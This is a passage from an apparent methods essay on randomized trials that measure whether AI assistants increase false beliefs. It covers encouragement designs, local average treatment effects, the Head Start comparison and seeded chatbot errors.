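Researchers can account for people's decisions about where to ask by randomly assigning access to an assistant and leaving everyone's usual sources alone. After a month, they test both groups and compare how many false beliefs each holds. The control group can still consult doctors, search engines and relatives, or drop a question, so the difference estimates the effect of access compared with what people usually do.

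If researchers test each group on whatever it looked up that month, the groups will have looked up different things. Before the random draw, researchers could instead have everyone list the questions they want answered, then test them on those questions afterwards. This misses questions that people think of only because an assistant is at hand. Asking people at random moments what they last wondered about would catch some of those, but might also prompt them to look up things they would otherwise have ignored.

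An access trial needs far more answers than a factorial experiment, because most answers from any source are right. In the earlier invented example, the assistant produced 8 false beliefs per 100 questions and the usual mix produced 7.05. Detecting that difference would take about 12,000 answers per group if everyone with access used the assistant for every question. If they used it for 40 percent of their questions, it would take about 73,000 per group.

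Keeping assistants away from the control group is also difficult. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, only randomly selected staff could open the company's AI assistant. Researchers cannot restrict the general public in this way, because people can open a free chatbot whenever they like. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, added participants' reported AI use to its analysis to test whether outside use had distorted the results. Four of the 71 estimates changed their level of significance, and none of the effects of the chatbot versions crossed the 5 percent threshold.

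Adjusting for who was a heavy user beforehand is sensible in a trial comparing versions of a chatbot, but it doesn't fix an access trial in which the control group also uses assistants. If the control group takes 30 percent of its questions to assistants and the access group takes 70 percent, the trial still measures the effect of a 40-point difference in use.

An access trial also can't measure credulity without a record of the wrong answers people saw, because people can end up with fewer false beliefs simply by using a more accurate source. Researchers would need participants' permission to log their conversations and searches, and someone would then have to check the answers for errors.

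### Encouraging some people to use an assistant

When researchers can't withhold assistants, they can still encourage a random half of their sample to use one, perhaps with an email and a free subscription. Some people would use the assistant with or without the email, and some would ignore it either way. The email can't affect what these people believe if it works only by changing who uses the assistant. The difference between the halves must therefore come from the people it persuaded:

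difference in false beliefs = share persuaded × effect of the assistant on them

If the email puts nobody off, the share persuaded is the difference in use between the halves. Dividing by it gives:

effect of the assistant = (false beliefs with email − false beliefs without) ÷ (use with email − use without)

Suppose 50 percent of the people who got the email use the assistant, compared with 20 percent of the others. The emailed half averages 9.8 false beliefs per 100 questions and the other half averages 10.4. Dividing the difference of −0.6 by the 0.30 difference in usage gives −2, so the assistant removed an average of 2 false beliefs per 100 questions for the people whom the email persuaded to use it. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. It doesn't apply to the 20 percent who would have used the assistant anyway, who are probably the heaviest users.

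*Directional AI Advice* (2026) applies the same calculation to a trial in Chinese healthcare that offered a health chatbot to randomly selected patients. Of those offered the chatbot, 17.1 percent used it. Among these users, it raised the likelihood of diagnostic testing by 16.1 percentage points and lowered the likelihood of a return visit within two weeks by 7 points. These effects are about five times as large as the average effects across everyone offered the chatbot.

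The division also magnifies random error. With take-up of 17.1 percent, a trial needs roughly 34 times as many people as with full take-up to estimate the effect of use equally precisely. In the email example, where use differs by 30 points, the trial needs about 11 times as many.

The calculation also fails if the encouragement changes beliefs other than through use of the assistant. An email that says "Don't guess about your medicines!" might send some people to a pharmacist, and the formula would count what they learned there as an effect of the assistant. A tip about checking sources would be worse, because it would teach the skill the study is trying to measure. *Generative AI in Action* similarly assumes that access affects results only through use.

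A different error arises if the email makes some people use the assistant less. The formula is valid only if everyone whose use changes because of the email changes in the same direction. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) sets the same requirement for experiments that can influence a conversation but not dictate it. The paper recommends finding out how people experience the encouragement before relying on it. Here, that could mean interviewing a few dozen people who got the email. Researchers should also measure use as a share of questions. Otherwise, if the email makes existing users ask more, researchers using the formula will attribute the effect to new users.

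### People with different fallbacks

The estimate of −2 is an average over people who would otherwise have done different things. *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2015) works through this problem for Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children. In 2002 a lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants were offered places. Test scores rose a little but the gains soon faded, so many commentators concluded that the programme didn't work.

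But many children who lost the lottery went to preschool elsewhere. In the first year, a Head Start offer reduced the share of children in other preschools from 31.5 to 8.3 percent, and the share at home from 55 to 9.5 percent. So about a third of the children whom the lottery moved into Head Start came from another preschool, often a similar, publicly funded one. Head Start raised scores by an average of about 0.25 standard deviations across all the children the lottery moved. Kline and Walters estimate a gain of about 0.37 for those who would have stayed at home and no clear gain for the rest.

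The same weighted average applies to an assistant. If s is the share of persuaded users who would otherwise have searched, and the rest would have asked nobody:

average effect = s × effect on those drawn from search + (1 − s) × effect on those drawn from no source

In the earlier invented figures, search produced 12.5 false beliefs per 100 questions, the assistant produced 8, and unasked questions produced none. The assistant's effect is therefore −4.5 for people who would otherwise have searched and +8 for people who would have consulted no source. If 80 percent would have searched, the average effect is 0.8 × (−4.5) + 0.2 × 8 = −2, as in the email trial. If a later campaign reaches people of whom only half would have searched, the average is +1.75. The assistant would seem to have gone from helping to harming, although it had not changed. The average is zero when 64 percent would have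 searched.

The 8 extra false beliefs also involve no added credulity. People who used to ask nobody got no wrong answers, so their readiness to believe one was never tested. They might have believed just as many errors if they had used a search engine. A trial that combines them with former searchers can find more false beliefs even if nobody has become more credulous.

An encouragement trial can estimate s by recording how much searching falls when assistant use rises, but it can't by itself separate the two effects. An average of −2 could equally mean that everyone has 2 fewer false beliefs. Kline and Walters had to assume that families' unobserved reasons for choosing a preschool were related to test scores in the same way across different kinds of families. Another team used a different method and only one of the tests, and estimated the gain for children who would otherwise have stayed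 at home at 0.21 instead of 0.37. Both teams found little or no gain for children who would otherwise have attended other preschools, so that finding seems fairly safe, but the size of the gain for children who would have stayed at home depends on the model.

Researchers starting a new study can do better by asking participants, before the random draw, where they would otherwise take each question. They can then compare encouraged and unencouraged people who gave the same answer. The comparison is fair because participants answered before anyone knew who would get the email. People overstate how often they would call the pharmacist, so it would help to check their answers against browsing records from the month before. The researchers could also encourage a third group to use a search engine, which would show what happens when people who would have asked nobody search instead.

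Kline and Walters don't regard the mixed average as a flaw. A government deciding whether to offer more Head Start places needs to know how children fare compared with how they would have fared in whatever care they would otherwise have received. The average measures this if the new children resemble those in the lottery. A regulator deciding whether to restrict assistants can use the average in a similar way, but finding out whether assistants make people more credulous requires the separate effects.

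### Seeding errors and recording what people check

In a hybrid of a factorial experiment and an access trial, researchers control whether the assistant is right but let people check its answers however they like. *The Decision to Verify* used this design with 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people (a tigress in Nepal and India). A chatbot's answer appeared above each question, and three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or visit any other website, while a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited.

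Checking was mostly a personal habit. 82 people opened an ordinary website on all six questions, while 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots checked less. Participants were no more likely to open an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so the errors didn't seem to prompt suspicion. If the same is true of search pages, Dana's checking habits would matter more than which source she uses.

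The experiment randomized which answers were wrong, so it can measure how much a wrong answer hurts people who are free to check it. But participants chose whether to check, so the effect of checking remains unknown. Participants who visited more AI sources than others were more often right, and the paper suggests checking one AI tool with another. However, participants were no more accurate on questions where they visited more AI sources than they usually did, so people who consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task. Researchers could test the advice by showing the search button on a random half of the questions, so that chance decides when people are encouraged to check.

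The study probably underestimates how many people accept whatever a chatbot tells them. Most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install an extension, and those who object to tracking may have different checking habits. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. Some of them were surely clicking through for the money, but a completely credulous user would behave the same way. It would be safer to publish the results with and without the excluded participants.

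The extension recorded which sites people visited but not what they read there, so a visit to a site that repeated the chatbot's mistake looks the same as a visit to one that corrected it. Since every participant saw the chatbot's answer first, the study also has no baseline for credulity. The most useful next experiment would add a second group that sees the same wrong answers at the top of a search page and can check them with the same tools. The difference between the groups in how many errors participants still accepted after checking would measure added credulity under fairly natural conditions.

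### Effects over time and on other people

All these designs normally assume that giving one person an assistant doesn't change what anyone else believes. If Dana gets a false belief about grapefruit from the assistant and passes it on to Tom, who is in the control group, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. A true belief would spread the same way, so the trial underestimates the assistant's effect whether it is good or bad.

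Some effects reach people who never talk to a user. Kline and Walters point out that when a child leaves another preschool for Head Start, a child who was at home may take the empty place and benefit too. If AI assistants answer easy questions that would have gone to pharmacists, the pharmacists may have more time for everyone else. They may also become less practised, or their employers may cut their hours.

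Researchers can capture some of this by randomising whole schools, workplaces or towns. They could give access to 20 percent of the people in some towns and 80 percent in others, then compare the people without access. Randomising groups requires more participants, however, because people in the same group resemble one another. With 100 students per school and a correlation of only 0.05 between them, the 1,090 answers needed in the factorial example rise to about 6,500, or 65 schools for each source. People in every town also use the same internet, so no experiment of this kind will show what happens when health pages lose their readers everywhere.

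In long trials, people in the control group tend to start getting the treatment. In the Head Start experiment, many families who had lost the lottery applied again. An offer of a place raised attendance by about 67 percentage points among all children in the first year, but by only 36 points in the second year among those who had entered the lottery at age three. By the fourth year, the estimated effect on that younger group's scores was 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included both zero and 0.3. Kline and Walters conclude that the evidence for fading was weaker than people had thought. A two-year trial of AI assistants could easily have the same problem. If half the control group were using an assistant by the end, a smaller difference between the groups could be reported as evidence that the effects wear off.

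Promising the control group access later might keep people from leaving, but it can change how they behave while they wait. Freedland and colleagues cite analyses of treatments for depression and social anxiety in which people on waiting lists improved less than people who got no treatment or a placebo. People waiting for an assistant might save up their questions, as one of the South Korean diary-keepers did, which would make the assistant look more useful than it is.

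### What a study should report

Freedland and colleagues want researchers to explain why they chose their control group, which alternatives they rejected and what the choice leaves unanswered. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations for stroke research, adds that they should describe both the control condition they planned and the one people actually received. For a study of assistants, that means publishing at least:

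- the question the study is meant to answer, and why this control group suits it
- what the control group actually used, including any assistants and AI summaries
- where participants would otherwise have taken their questions, and how the researchers found out
- how often each source was wrong, with the full text of any errors the researchers planted
- acceptance of right and wrong answers from each source, with the number of people and of questions
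- how many people used the assistant in each group, and results for everyone assigned to a group as well as for users
- who dropped out or was excluded, and how the results change if they count
- how long the study lasted, and whether participants could influence one another
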